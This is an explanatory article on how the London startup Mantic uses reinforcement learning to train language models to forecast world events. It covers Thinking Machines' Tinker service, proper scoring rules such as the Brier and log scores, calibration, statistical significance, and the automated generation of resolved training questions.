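# How Mantic trains language models to forecast world events

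## What Mantic built, and the ideas behind it

Mantic is a London startup that trains large language models to forecast world events. Its systems research questions about politics, economics or business and answer each with a probability. The company has described the training in two guest posts on the website of Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company whose training service it uses. The posts, published in March 2026 and on 24 November 2026, cover different models, which Mantic trained differently and tested on different questions.

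The first post, Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, describes how Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify. Mantic used about 10,000 yes-or-no questions to train it to turn research done by other programs into a probability. On questions from a forecasting contest, the model scored well below the strongest general-purpose models before training and marginally above them afterward.

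The second, Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), describes how Mantic trained Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, to do both the research and the prediction. The trained model is about as accurate as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at its medium setting, and each forecast costs a fifteenth as much.

The March post opened by describing the best AI forecasters as "approaching superforecaster-level accuracy" on questions about world politics and the news. The phrase describes the leading systems in general, not the result of Mantic's training. The contest scores Mantic cited in support, including its own, came from off-the-shelf models with no forecasting-specific training. Mantic set out to test whether such training could improve on them.

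### Judgmental forecasting

Mantic works on judgmental forecasting, which means using research and reasoning to assign probabilities to events when there is too little data for a statistical model. One example from Thinking Machines' March post is "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?" Someone answering in autumn 2025 would want to know about the military buildup in the Caribbean, President Trump's statements and the health of the Venezuelan economy. Mantic's search programs look for this information. The harder part is deciding how much weight to give each factor and settling on a probability.

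A power company that wants to forecast next Tuesday's demand for electricity has years of hourly readings. Next Tuesday will probably resemble earlier Tuesdays, so a curve fitted to those readings and adjusted for the weather will do well. In the Venezuelan case there is very little data to fit a curve to, because American attacks on other states are few and each arose from its own circumstances. A good forecaster will still count them, since a rough historical frequency is a better starting point than none. But someone has to judge which precedents belong in the count and how far the present case differs from them, because no formula can settle those questions.

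The answer to a judgmental question can be a number instead of yes or no. Mantic's November training used mostly quantitative questions, such as how many vessels remained in the Persian Gulf according to the latest figure Japan's Foreign Ministry had reported by 30 June 2026. The forecaster assigns probabilities across a range of possible numbers. A short series of earlier counts may be available, but the next count depends mainly on what governments and shipping companies decide. Extrapolation is then one of several inputs, and the November agent can look up economic time series and run code on them.

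### Superforecasters

Mantic compares its systems with superforecasters, a name that comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about fundamentals, and began to collect their predictions in a form that could be checked against events. His 2005 book reported that the specialists had done barely better than chance.

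Some people do much better than that. Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers in forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers estimated probabilities for several hundred questions about world affairs. The organisers scored every answer and, after each season, named the most accurate 2% or so "superforecasters". *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, popularised the word and described how these people work. They tend to start from how often similar things have happened before, break the question into parts, adjust their estimate in small steps as news comes in, and keep track of their own accuracy.

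A superforecaster is a person whose record places them among the most accurate in large forecasting contests. They may have no credentials in the subject they are forecasting. Metaculus, a website that runs public forecasting contests, pays its own group of "Pro" forecasters. The two groups are comparable and some people belong to both, but a result against one does not automatically apply to the other.

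It is unclear how much of forecasting skill is ordinary judgment. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, another AI forecasting company, used to think that language models were at a disadvantage because they lack the tacit sense of how things go that people get from life experience. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he gives that sense less weight. He argues that people often rely on judgment because analysis would take them too long, and that a program that can do a week of analysis in half an hour has less need to. In one recent contest, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's own files. If de Neufville is right, a forecasting model has to learn how to find and work through evidence as well as how to weigh it. Mantic's March training covered only the weighing, and its November training covered both.

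### How a model can practise on the past

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its developer sets them by having the program repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The date after which that collection contains nothing is the model's knowledge cutoff. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-NVFP4*, the published description of an earlier Inkling model, mentions this limit, as does the documentation of most models. The cutoff makes it possible to train a forecaster, though it is a nuisance for most users.

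If a model's training text ends in mid-2024, its trainers can ask it to predict a 2025 election and immediately compare its answer with the known result, which isn't in that text. This doesn't work with human forecasters, who can't unlearn last year's news, so Tetlock had to wait for the experts' predictions to come due. Mantic's training questions for the March post ran from August 2024 to December 2025, entirely after the knowledge cutoff of gpt-oss-120b. This gave Mantic about sixteen months of resolved events to train the model on without waiting.

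Mantic fine-tunes language models, which means it takes a model another developer has finished and trains it further on a narrower task, shifting its weights somewhat. It does this with reinforcement learning. The model tries a question several times, each attempt receives a reward (a number measuring how good the final forecast was), and the training program adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Another way to fine-tune is to have the model imitate good answers, but that does not work well here because nobody has thousands of example answers, and what actually happened is a poor guide to what a sensible person should have said beforehand.

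A rollout is a single complete attempt at a question, from the prompt to the final forecast. Suppose the question is whether a government will fall before June, one rollout forecasts 15%, another forecasts 60%, and the government survives. The 15% rollout earns more reward, and the model becomes slightly more likely to reason that way again. But 15% may have been the worse forecast, because a shaky government can survive by luck, in which case careless reasoning is rewarded. One question therefore teaches the model very little, and the method depends on having thousands of them, over which the luck should roughly cancel out.

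Rollouts in the two posts differ in whether they include the research. In the March work, Mantic ran its search programs once on each question before training began and stored the results, and every rollout started from that fixed text. An Inkling 2 Small rollout includes the searching, so the reward can also favour looking in the right places. However, the research tools then have to handle repeated requests from thousands of rollouts running at the same time.

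Treating the recent past as the future creates two problems. First, a model with a search tool can look up what happened unless its tools hide everything later than the prediction time, the date from which it is supposed to be forecasting. Much of Mantic's engineering goes into hiding this information. Second, each new model has a later knowledge cutoff, which leaves a shorter period to test on. Inkling 2 Small's knowledge ends on 15 September 2026, and the post about it came out on 24 November. Mantic drew its 200 test questions from the time between those dates, so none can have required a forecast more than ten weeks ahead.

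That rule keeps answers to the test questions out of the text Inkling 2 Small learned from, but it may not do the same for the training questions. Thinking Machines' November post gives an example training question, about vessels in the Persian Gulf, that concerns a date eleven weeks before the cutoff, so the text could in principle contain the answer. Where it does, the model practices remembering to some extent instead of forecasting. This would make the training less efficient, but it would not inflate the score on questions from after the cutoff, because the model could not have memorized their answers.

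### What Tinker does

Fine-tuning a model with 120 billion weights takes many specialised processors working together, and coordinating them takes specialist skill. Thinking Machines, founded by the former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, sells a service called Tinker that handles this for its users. Tinker began in private beta on 1 October 2025, according to Crouse (2025), in *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*. The user writes an ordinary Python program that sets out what the model should attempt, how to reward it and how to update it. Tinker runs the heavy computation on Thinking Machines' computers, scheduling the work, allocating the processors and saving copies of the model along the way, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025).

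The user still has to supply everything specific to the task. Olujinmi writes in *Tinker Is a Hosted Fine-Tuning Service for Open Source LLMs* that collecting and checking data remains the bottleneck with such services, and Mantic's experience supports this. Mantic had to find tens of thousands of questions with known answers, build research tools that return only what a reader could have found on a given past date, and design a reward that works despite the role of luck. The November post is mostly about these three problems. Mantic says that Tinker scales easily to thousands of simultaneous rollouts, that one of its training methods cut the running time of experiments to a third, and that it is cost-effective.

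Tinker works with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. At the time of the March post, these all came from other companies. Mantic chose gpt-oss-120b because, before training, it forecast better than any other model on the service except Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that was slower and more expensive to train. Thinking Machines released its own model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was concentrating on models that customers adapt, rather than trying to beat OpenAI or Anthropic on general benchmarks. A small Inkling that matches a far more expensive model at one task after a customer has trained it is a good advertisement for that strategy.

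### The company and its aim

Toby Shevlane, a former researcher at Google DeepMind, and Ben Day, who has a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge, founded Mantic in 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Mantic — AI Forecasting Research* records a $610,000 grant in September 2024 for research on the forecasting ability of language models and for applying it to AI governance. Mantic launched publicly in August 2025 with $4 million from investors. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reports that the London venture fund Episode 1 led that round and the trading firm DRW took part.

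A much larger round is less certain. According to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), Mantic announced on 18 September 2026 that it had raised $25 million from a group led by Radical Ventures and including Microsoft's venture fund, Balderton Capital, DRW and Thinking Machines Lab. Eclibra is a Russian-language site, and the article's byline belongs to an AI agent. The headline also calls all 676 people in a contest where Mantic beat the human entrants superforecasters, although the text says only that professionals were among them. The date and investors are specific enough to be plausible, but the round is best treated as unconfirmed. If the report is correct, Thinking Machines is an investor in Mantic as well as its supplier and the publisher of both posts.

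Mantic's home page describes its purpose as solving forecasting and radically improving decisions across the economy. In the November post, Mantic proposes to do this by making forecasts so cheap that people can have them in very large numbers. It estimates that the major prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, cover only about 1,000 interesting global issues, excluding sports, cryptocurrency prices and bets on what somebody will say. People would find answers to far more questions than that useful. As a demonstration, Mantic had its agent forecast the 2027 revenue and earnings per share of every company in the S&P 500 under 50 scenarios, once assuming that the scenario happens and once assuming that it does not. This made 100,000 forecasts, more than any panel of superforecasters could produce at a realistic price.

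De Neufville gives perhaps the best reason to think anyone needs so many forecasts. Decision makers have never quite known what to do with a single probability. They also want to know why something is likely, what would make it less likely, and how the odds would change if they acted differently. That means asking many related questions, and human forecasters are usually too slow and too expensive for this. Harford thinks something is lost when forecasts are produced this way. Part of the value of a forecasting exercise is the thinking people do together to reach the number, and Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised. Someone who buys 100,000 finished forecasts gets none of that. The objection is strongest when a small group must think hard about one large decision, and weaker for a table of company earnings that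 nobody would otherwise have drawn up.

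## How a probability forecast is scored

A forecast of 30% means that events like the one being forecast happen about three times in ten, so a single outcome can't show whether the forecast was right. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts. A formula called a scoring rule gives each forecast a number based on the stated probability and what happened, and the average of those numbers is the forecaster's record. Mantic needs scoring rules to compare finished models and to reward rollouts during training.

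### Three scores for yes-or-no questions

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier added the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so the original scores are twice today's and run from 0 to 2.

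The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast that put 100% on the right answer scores ln 1 = 0 and any other forecast scores below zero, so higher is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores −0.22 if it happens and −1.61 if it doesn't.

Scores that are always negative confuse people, so Metaculus rescales them. Its baseline score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability assigned to the true outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* derives this by subtracting the log score of a 50% answer and scaling the result so that certainty in the right answer scores 100. An answer of 50% scores 0, and each halving of p lowers the score by 100 points.

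| Probability on what happened | Brier score | Log score | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | −0.01 | +99 |
| 80% | 0.04 | −0.22 | +68 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.64 | −1.61 | −132 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 | −564 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 | −897 |

### Why honest answers score best

Brier worried that forecasters would aim for a good score instead of an honest forecast. Working out which forecast will score well is often easier than working out the weather, and a badly chosen rule encourages forecasters to do that instead. The most obvious rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they put on what happened, has this fault. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who honestly says 17% will average 0.72, while one who says 5% will average 0.80 and one who says 0% will do better still.

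The Brier score doesn't have this problem, as a little algebra shows. Let q be the forecaster's real probability for the event and p the one they state. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; otherwise it is p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot affect the last term. The squared term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so only the honest answer has the lowest expected score.

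The expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope as p changes is (q − p) / (p(1 − p)), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the expected score is highest at p = q. The baseline score is the log score multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, so its expected value is also highest at p = q.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. A rule is merely proper if other forecasts can match that score but not beat it. One such rule gives a point whenever the outcome the forecaster rated more likely happens. Someone who believes an outcome is 80% likely expects the same score from saying 51% or 99%, so this rule would be a poor way to teach a model to give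 probabilities.

A strictly proper reward makes it possible to train a forecaster on outcomes alone. Nobody knows the real probability that a given government will fall, so Mantic can't reward a model for stating it. But if the reward is strictly proper, the average reward over many similar cases is highest when the stated probability matches how often the event happens.

### What a bad miss costs

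If a forecaster says 1% and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. Saying 0.1% would have raised it only to 0.998. The log score is −4.6 at 1% and −6.9 at 0.1%, and it has no lower limit. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong scores minus infinity, which later successes cannot offset. Metaculus avoids this by restricting yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which makes −897 the worst possible baseline score.

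This can change how forecasters rank. Suppose each event in a set has an 80% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 99% every time beats one who always says 50% on the Brier score, but loses to them on the baseline score. Their expected Brier scores are 0.196 and 0.25, where lower is better, and their expected baseline scores are −34 and 0, where higher is better. An honest forecaster, who says 80%, does best on both, with an expected Brier score of 0.16 and an expected baseline score of +28.

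The two scores also differ in how much weight they give to errors in small probabilities. Forecasting 0.1% when the real chance is 1% lowers the baseline score by about two points on average, as does forecasting 58% when the real chance is 50%. The Brier score penalizes the second error about eighty times as much as the first. Metaculus says it prefers log scores for this reason, because it wants to forecast unlikely events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% is important.

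Gneiting and Raftery set out a result that makes the choice of score less arbitrary. It can be explained using people who must decide whether to take a precaution, each of whom acts once the probability passes some threshold. One person might buy cheap insurance against a ruinous loss at 1%, while another might wait for 50% before an expensive evacuation. A proper score is equivalent to a weighted sum of the losses all these people incur when they rely on the forecast. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The log score gives a threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so the person who acts at 1% counts about 25 times as much as the person who acts at 50%.

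On this view, neither score is better for every purpose. The log score suits a forecaster whose customers care about rare disasters, but a few very bad forecasts can dominate its average, making it noisier. The Brier score worked better as the reward in Mantic's March training, probably in part because it cannot exceed 1.

### Numerical questions

When the answer is a number, the forecaster spreads probability over a range. If the number can take any value in that range, each exact value has zero probability, so the log score uses the probability density at the outcome, which is the height of the forecaster's probability curve at that point.

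Suppose two forecasters predict how many ships will remain in a gulf. One spreads probability evenly from 100 to 150, a density of 0.02 per ship, and the other spreads it evenly from 120 to 140, a density of 0.05. If the answer is 130, the wide forecast scores ln 0.02 = −3.9 and the narrow one scores higher, at ln 0.05 = −3.0. If the answer is 145, the wide forecast still scores −3.9, but the narrow one scores minus infinity. The log score is strictly proper for densities too, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by choosing the width that matches its actual uncertainty.

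These numbers depend on the unit. Counting ships in dozens would multiply both densities by twelve and raise both scores by the same amount, so only the difference between two forecasters' scores on the same question is meaningful. The November post reports mean log scores on numerical questions, which are also best read as differences between forecasters. A lead of 1 (one "nat", the unit of the natural logarithm) means that one forecaster typically put 2.7 times as much probability on the outcome as the other.

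Metaculus removes the unit by scaling each question's range to a length of 1, so a flat forecast has a density of about 1. It also adds 0.01 to every density and limits how tall a peak can be. After Metaculus rescales the scores, numerical baseline scores run from −230 to +183. When the answer must be a whole number, Metaculus scores the probability given to that number instead of a density. This closes a loophole that Gneiting and Raftery describe from a 2005 prediction contest, where the log score encouraged entrants to place very tall, thin spikes on the few values that could occur.

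Some statisticians object that the log score gives no credit for being close. If the ship count is 119, a forecaster who put all their probability on 120 to 140 scores as badly as one who put it all on 300 to 320. Meteorologists often use the continuous ranked probability score, which gives credit for a near miss because it adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will the number be at most x?" The objection matters less when forecasters draw smooth curves with some probability in the tails, since a curve that peaks near the answer is usually fairly high at the answer too.

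### What 38.6 and 45.8 mean

In the March post, training raised gpt-oss-120b's average baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8. Because the score is logarithmic, its average corresponds to a geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to what actually happened. The geometric average of n probabilities is the nth root of their product. Solving 100 × (1 + log₂ p) = 38.6 gives an average of about 65% before training, and the same calculation with 45.8 gives about 69% afterwards.

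Four percentage points is a bigger difference than it may sound, because the useful part of the scale is narrower than 0 to 100. Thinking Machines reports that a forecaster with no knowledge of the news would have scored 22.3 by answering 18.8% to every question, the rate at which similar questions had resolved yes in the previous contest. The model's lead over that strategy grew from 16.3 points to 23.5.

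The average score of 22.3 also implies that about 23% of the test questions resolved yes, since an answer of 18.8% earns about 70 points on a "no" and loses about 141 on a "yes". Someone who had known that frequency in advance and answered 23% every time would have scored less than a point higher. Most events that people ask about don't happen by the date in the question, and a forecaster who knows only this can score well above zero.

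A few misses can also change a geometric average a lot. A forecaster who assigns 70% to the truth on each of 100 questions scores 48.5. Assigning it 1% on just one of those questions would lower the score by 6 points, which is most of the gain from training. A model can therefore raise its score substantially by making fewer confident mistakes, even if it learns nothing new about the world.

### Calibration and telling events apart

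A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Brier checked this for 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained half the time, and when they gave it less than 20%, it rained 7% of the time. They were badly overconfident when they gave rain a high probability, but their forecasts clearly helped distinguish wet days from dry ones.

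That second ability is called discrimination. Meteorologists call it resolution, but forecasting sites use that word for settling a question. A forecaster can have one ability without the other. Suppose 20 of 100 possible events happen. Ann gives every event a 20% chance. Ben gives 20 events an 80% chance, and 16 of them happen; he gives the other 80 a 5% chance, and 4 of them happen. Cat picks the same 20 events as Ben but gives them a 99% chance and the rest a 1% chance.

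| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Tells events apart? | Brier score | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | No | 0.160 | 27.8 |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | 0.070 | 62.6 |
| Cat | No | Yes | 0.079 | 45.5 |

The Brier score splits exactly into these parts. The starting value, 0.16, depends only on how common the events are. Discrimination lowers both Ben's and Cat's scores by 0.09, and overconfidence raises Cat's by 0.0085. The same overconfidence lowers Cat's baseline score by 17 points.

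Cat's fault is easy to fix. Anyone who has seen her track record can read her 99% as 80% and her 1% as 5%, which makes her forecasts the same as Ben's. A similar correction can't help Ann, because her forecasts contain no information about which events are likelier. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert make the general point that a statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle but cannot add discrimination.

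Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of a good forecaster, and researchers usually report it beside an overall score. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested forecasting models on 1,265 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score and calibration with expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which would be zero for Ann.

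### How many questions a comparison needs

Scores contain a lot of luck, so a small lead over a few questions may mean nothing. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and the difference between their baseline scores has a standard deviation of 40 points across questions (an assumed figure). The standard error of the average difference, which is roughly how far luck alone tends to move it, is 40 divided by the square root of the number of questions. For the 200 questions in Mantic's November test, that is 2.8 points.

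With a standard error of 2.8, two equally good forecasters would score at least 1 point apart about 70% of the time, so a 1-point lead is not good evidence that the leader is better. They would score at least 7 points apart only about one time in 75. It would take 6,400 questions to show that a 1-point lead was real by the usual standard of two standard errors.

Both forecasters should answer the same questions. Even the person who always says 18.8% scores either +70 or −141 on each question, with a standard deviation of about 88 points. If two such people answered separate sets of 200 questions, the difference between their average scores would have a standard error of nearly 9 points, compared with zero if they answered the same set. One set might also be easier. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same situations, so the March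 model's 45.8 can't be compared with a score from another contest.

Metaculus' contests between professional forecasters and AI systems illustrate these margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. That implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the result is indistinguishable from a tie. In earlier seasons the professionals' leads of 11, 18 and 20 points were statistically significant, but one of 9 points was not.

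The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares superforecasters with the prediction market on the decisions of four central banks. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.135 against Polymarket's 0.159. But all the daily forecasts about one meeting are scored against the same outcome, so a surprise affects all their scores. The relevant sample size is the number of meetings, which is far smaller, and even their outcomes are related because central banks respond to the same inflation.

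With few questions, an overconfident forecaster can also beat a calibrated one by luck. In a simulation in Thinking Machines' November post, the overconfident forecast scored higher in 60% of 250 cases. It usually won by a little but occasionally lost by a lot, so the calibrated forecast was ahead by 1.16 nats on average. In a contest with few questions, someone who only wants to finish first may do best by overstating their confidence, even though the score on each question is strictly proper. Metaculus therefore calls its tournament scoring "essentially proper" only when there are enough independent questions.

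## Producing thousands of training questions

Luck evens out only over a large number of questions, and training uses far more of them than testing does. Mantic found very few questions worth training on at the obvious sources, the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, even though these sites have resolved hundreds of thousands of questions under published rules.

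### Why public questions run out

Mantic started from about 848,000 numerical questions that the three sites resolved in 2026, according to Thinking Machines' November post. Removing duplicates left about 304,000, and then removing questions about sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices left about 6,600. Mantic also dropped questions it considered low-quality, such as what somebody will say, how many views a video will get or what a price will be the next day. About 3,900 remained, fewer than one in 200 of the original questions.

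The topic filter removed 98% of the non-duplicate questions. Prediction markets list what their customers want to bet on, and much of that is sport. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column unrelated to the company, reports that sport makes up 81% of the money traded each month on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket. Polymarket customers also bet $686,000 on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week.

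Raw counts are also misleading because a single event can become many questions. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a worked example for Tinker users, turns 869 prediction-market events into 5,232 yes-or-no questions. A football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid becomes three questions (whether Paris wins, whether Madrid wins and whether they draw), so a model that practises on all three has still seen only one match.

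Mantic could have trained on the 3,900 questions, but its public test questions had to come from the same small pool, and more training data helps. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small Meta model on question sets of different sizes, and its forecasts kept improving as the sets grew. They also point out that any fixed set loses value as models' knowledge cutoffs move later, so a company that keeps training new forecasters has to keep finding new questions.

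### From an article to a resolved question

Chandak and colleagues had language models write questions from news articles, and released the resulting dataset as OpenForesight. For example, on 17 July 2025 the Guardian's live blog reported that Ukraine's parliament had confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister. A language model used the article to write a question about who "will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine" by that date.

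The model also wrote a line of background, explaining that parliament was due to vote, and a resolution rule. The rule specified the source that would settle the question (an official announcement by the parliament), the deadline and the form of the answer (the person's full name). The model copied the answer from the article, so this method produces questions that are already resolved.

Next, the program sets the resolution date to the date the model proposed or the article's date, whichever is earlier, because articles sometimes report events late. Chandak and colleagues showed their forecasting models no news from the month before resolution, so this question's prediction time is in mid-June.

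A second model, from a different developer, did most of the filtering. It checked that the article supported the answer, that the question was about the future and that only one answer fitted. It chose the best of up to three questions from each article and rewrote any wording that revealed the answer. Finally, a plain text search discarded questions that still contained the answer, so in this example any question that mentioned Svyrydenko would be discarded.

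The Ukrainian question passed all these checks, but it reveals that parliament would vote on a new prime minister, which a forecaster relying on news from mid-June, a month before the vote, couldn't have known. The text search can't catch this kind of clue, because Svyrydenko's name doesn't appear in the question. Mantic's March questions took the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" This one might become "Will Ukraine's parliament confirm a new prime minister before 1 August 2025?" The answer is yes, but the forecaster now has to judge how likely a change is.

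### Questions written with hindsight

Yes-or-no questions written from news articles have a different problem. Most of the answers will be yes, because news mostly covers things that happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examined a dataset whose makers had tried to correct for this by adding altered questions with the opposite answer. Weak classifiers still got more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions right by exploiting shortcuts.

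One question in that dataset was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the detail suggests that the event took place. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are overly specific in this way, though they admit that the judgment is subjective.

Writing questions in hindsight also leaves out some that people would have asked beforehand. Suppose a company shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have tried to predict its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the answer would have been zero. But few journalists write about a company that no longer exists, so a program that writes questions from late-2025 news is unlikely to produce this one. A model trained on the resulting questions would underestimate how often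 companies fail.

The remedy is to write each question from news published before the prediction time and look up the answer separately. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) collect news articles published up to a chosen date. A program uses them to write a yes-or-no question whose answer should be known later, and a separate model with access to later news determines what happened. If that model isn't confident, they discard the question. Discarding uncertain cases is sensible, but it may tilt the remaining questions towards events that happened, because it is usually easier to confirm that something happened than that it didn't.

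Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, did the same thing in real time. In late September and early October 2025, their system wrote questions about the rest of the year, and the team resolved the questions in January 2026. The system gave each of 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles, to a model that could search the web. Search was necessary because models without it wrote questions such as whether a space mission would take place by the end of 2025, when its organisers had already moved it to 2026.

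About 29% of those questions resolved yes, close to the 30% that Bosse and colleagues give for Metaculus. The share of yes answers is an easy check on any generated set, since a much higher share suggests that the question writer knew what had happened. The questions had a different bias, however. Many were about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and the answer was almost always no. A forecaster should know this, but it doesn't need hundreds of examples to learn it.

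Another way to rule out hindsight is to wait for the answers. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses templates to produce about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites, and keeps 500 of them. The model forecasts in the evening and receives its reward the following night. Collecting 45,000 questions at that rate would take 90 days. But one example question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a two-degree range, and Mantic throws out questions about the weather, as well as those about next-day prices. Questions about the next three months would take three months to produce a reward, which is why Mantic trains its models on questions about past events.

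### How many questions survive, and how many answers are right

Most generated questions are unusable. The three projects that Mantic's work most resembles compare as follows.

| Project | Questions written | Questions kept | Accuracy of answers | Effect of training on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | 14,073 | 1,499 (11%) | About 95%, from a check of 100 by hand | None reported; built for testing |
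| Turtel and colleagues | Not reported | 5,620, of which 5,120 for training | Not measured | Brier score on Metaculus questions fell from 0.247 to 0.179 |
| Chandak and colleagues | 744,963 | 52,183 (7%) | 95% match the source article | Unfiltered questions made the model worse; filtered ones improved it |

A stricter filter can leave very few questions. *FutureSim* (2026) used the same basic method as OpenForesight on more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles and kept 330 questions.

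In OpenForesight, 60% of the candidates failed the first check, usually because the article did not clearly settle the question. Keeping only one question per article removed many more. Chandak and colleagues then threw out all questions with numerical answers and some other types of question, which more than halved what was left. Mantic wanted mostly numerical questions for its November training, so the 7% is only a rough guide to how many articles Mantic would need.

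Bosse and colleagues used a separate AI agent for each check. One rated the question's quality, another looked for ambiguity, and a third judged whether an agent could find the answer. A question had to get the highest rating from all three. Even so, when outside forecasters reviewed 149 questions, they accepted only 75%. They considered 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. These results are consistent with the project's estimate that about 96% of its questions were sound. That estimate counts a question as unsound only if it would have to be annulled, so it includes trivial questions with clear answers among the sound ones.

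To measure the accuracy of the automatic answers, an expert forecaster resolved 100 questions by hand. Four of the automatic answers were wrong. Two had yes and no reversed, and two were for questions that should have been annulled. With a sample this small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%. The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, so resolving 45,000 questions by hand would take nearly 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

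The 95% figure for OpenForesight is a narrower measure of how often a model produced the recorded answer when Chandak and colleagues gave it the question and its source article. It shows that the answers usually agree with the articles, but the test doesn't check whether the articles were accurate or the questions were sensible.

### What wrong answers do to a forecaster

A few wrong answers matter most for very likely and very unlikely events. Suppose an event has a probability q and the resolver reverses a fraction e of all answers at random. The event will then appear in the data as having happened with probability

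q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e.

If q is 1% and e is 2%, this comes to about 3%. A model rewarded according to these answers will learn to predict 3% for events that happen 1% of the time, and 97% for events that happen 99% of the time. At 50% the errors cancel out. Paleka and colleagues also point out that when some answers are wrong, forecasters can get a better log score by moving their extreme probabilities toward 50% than by reporting them honestly.

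Real errors are more common when the question is whether something obscure happened. Nobody is likely to record by mistake that the United States attacked Greenland, because an attack would have been widely reported. One question in Bosse and colleagues' set, which the resolving agents got wrong, was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations connected with Venezuela to its sanctions list under certain orders. Answering it reliably requires checking the sanctions database itself, because a search can find no reports of new sanctions even when there were some.

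Changes to a web page can cause errors too. Another question was whether the US transport department would list any road safety grants on its website between mid-October and the end of December. One model opened the page in January, found that it had last been updated in that period, and answered without checking what had changed. Another model found archived copies of the page and compared them.

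Disagreement is the most useful sign of such errors, and of ambiguous rules. Bosse and colleagues had three agents, all running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, resolve each of 1,499 questions. They brought in a model from Anthropic for the 131 questions on which the three were not unanimous. The two agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third agent, which had different instructions, on about 100. Copies of one model therefore make some of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions on their own, although the expert found three in a sample of 100 that needed annulling.

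### Why uncurated questions made a model worse

Questions that contain their own answers do more harm than wrong answers, which add noise. Chandak and colleagues told their question-writing model not to reveal the answer, but over 40% of the questions that passed the first rounds of selection contained it word for word. Rewriting fixed about 90% of these, and a text search removed the rest.

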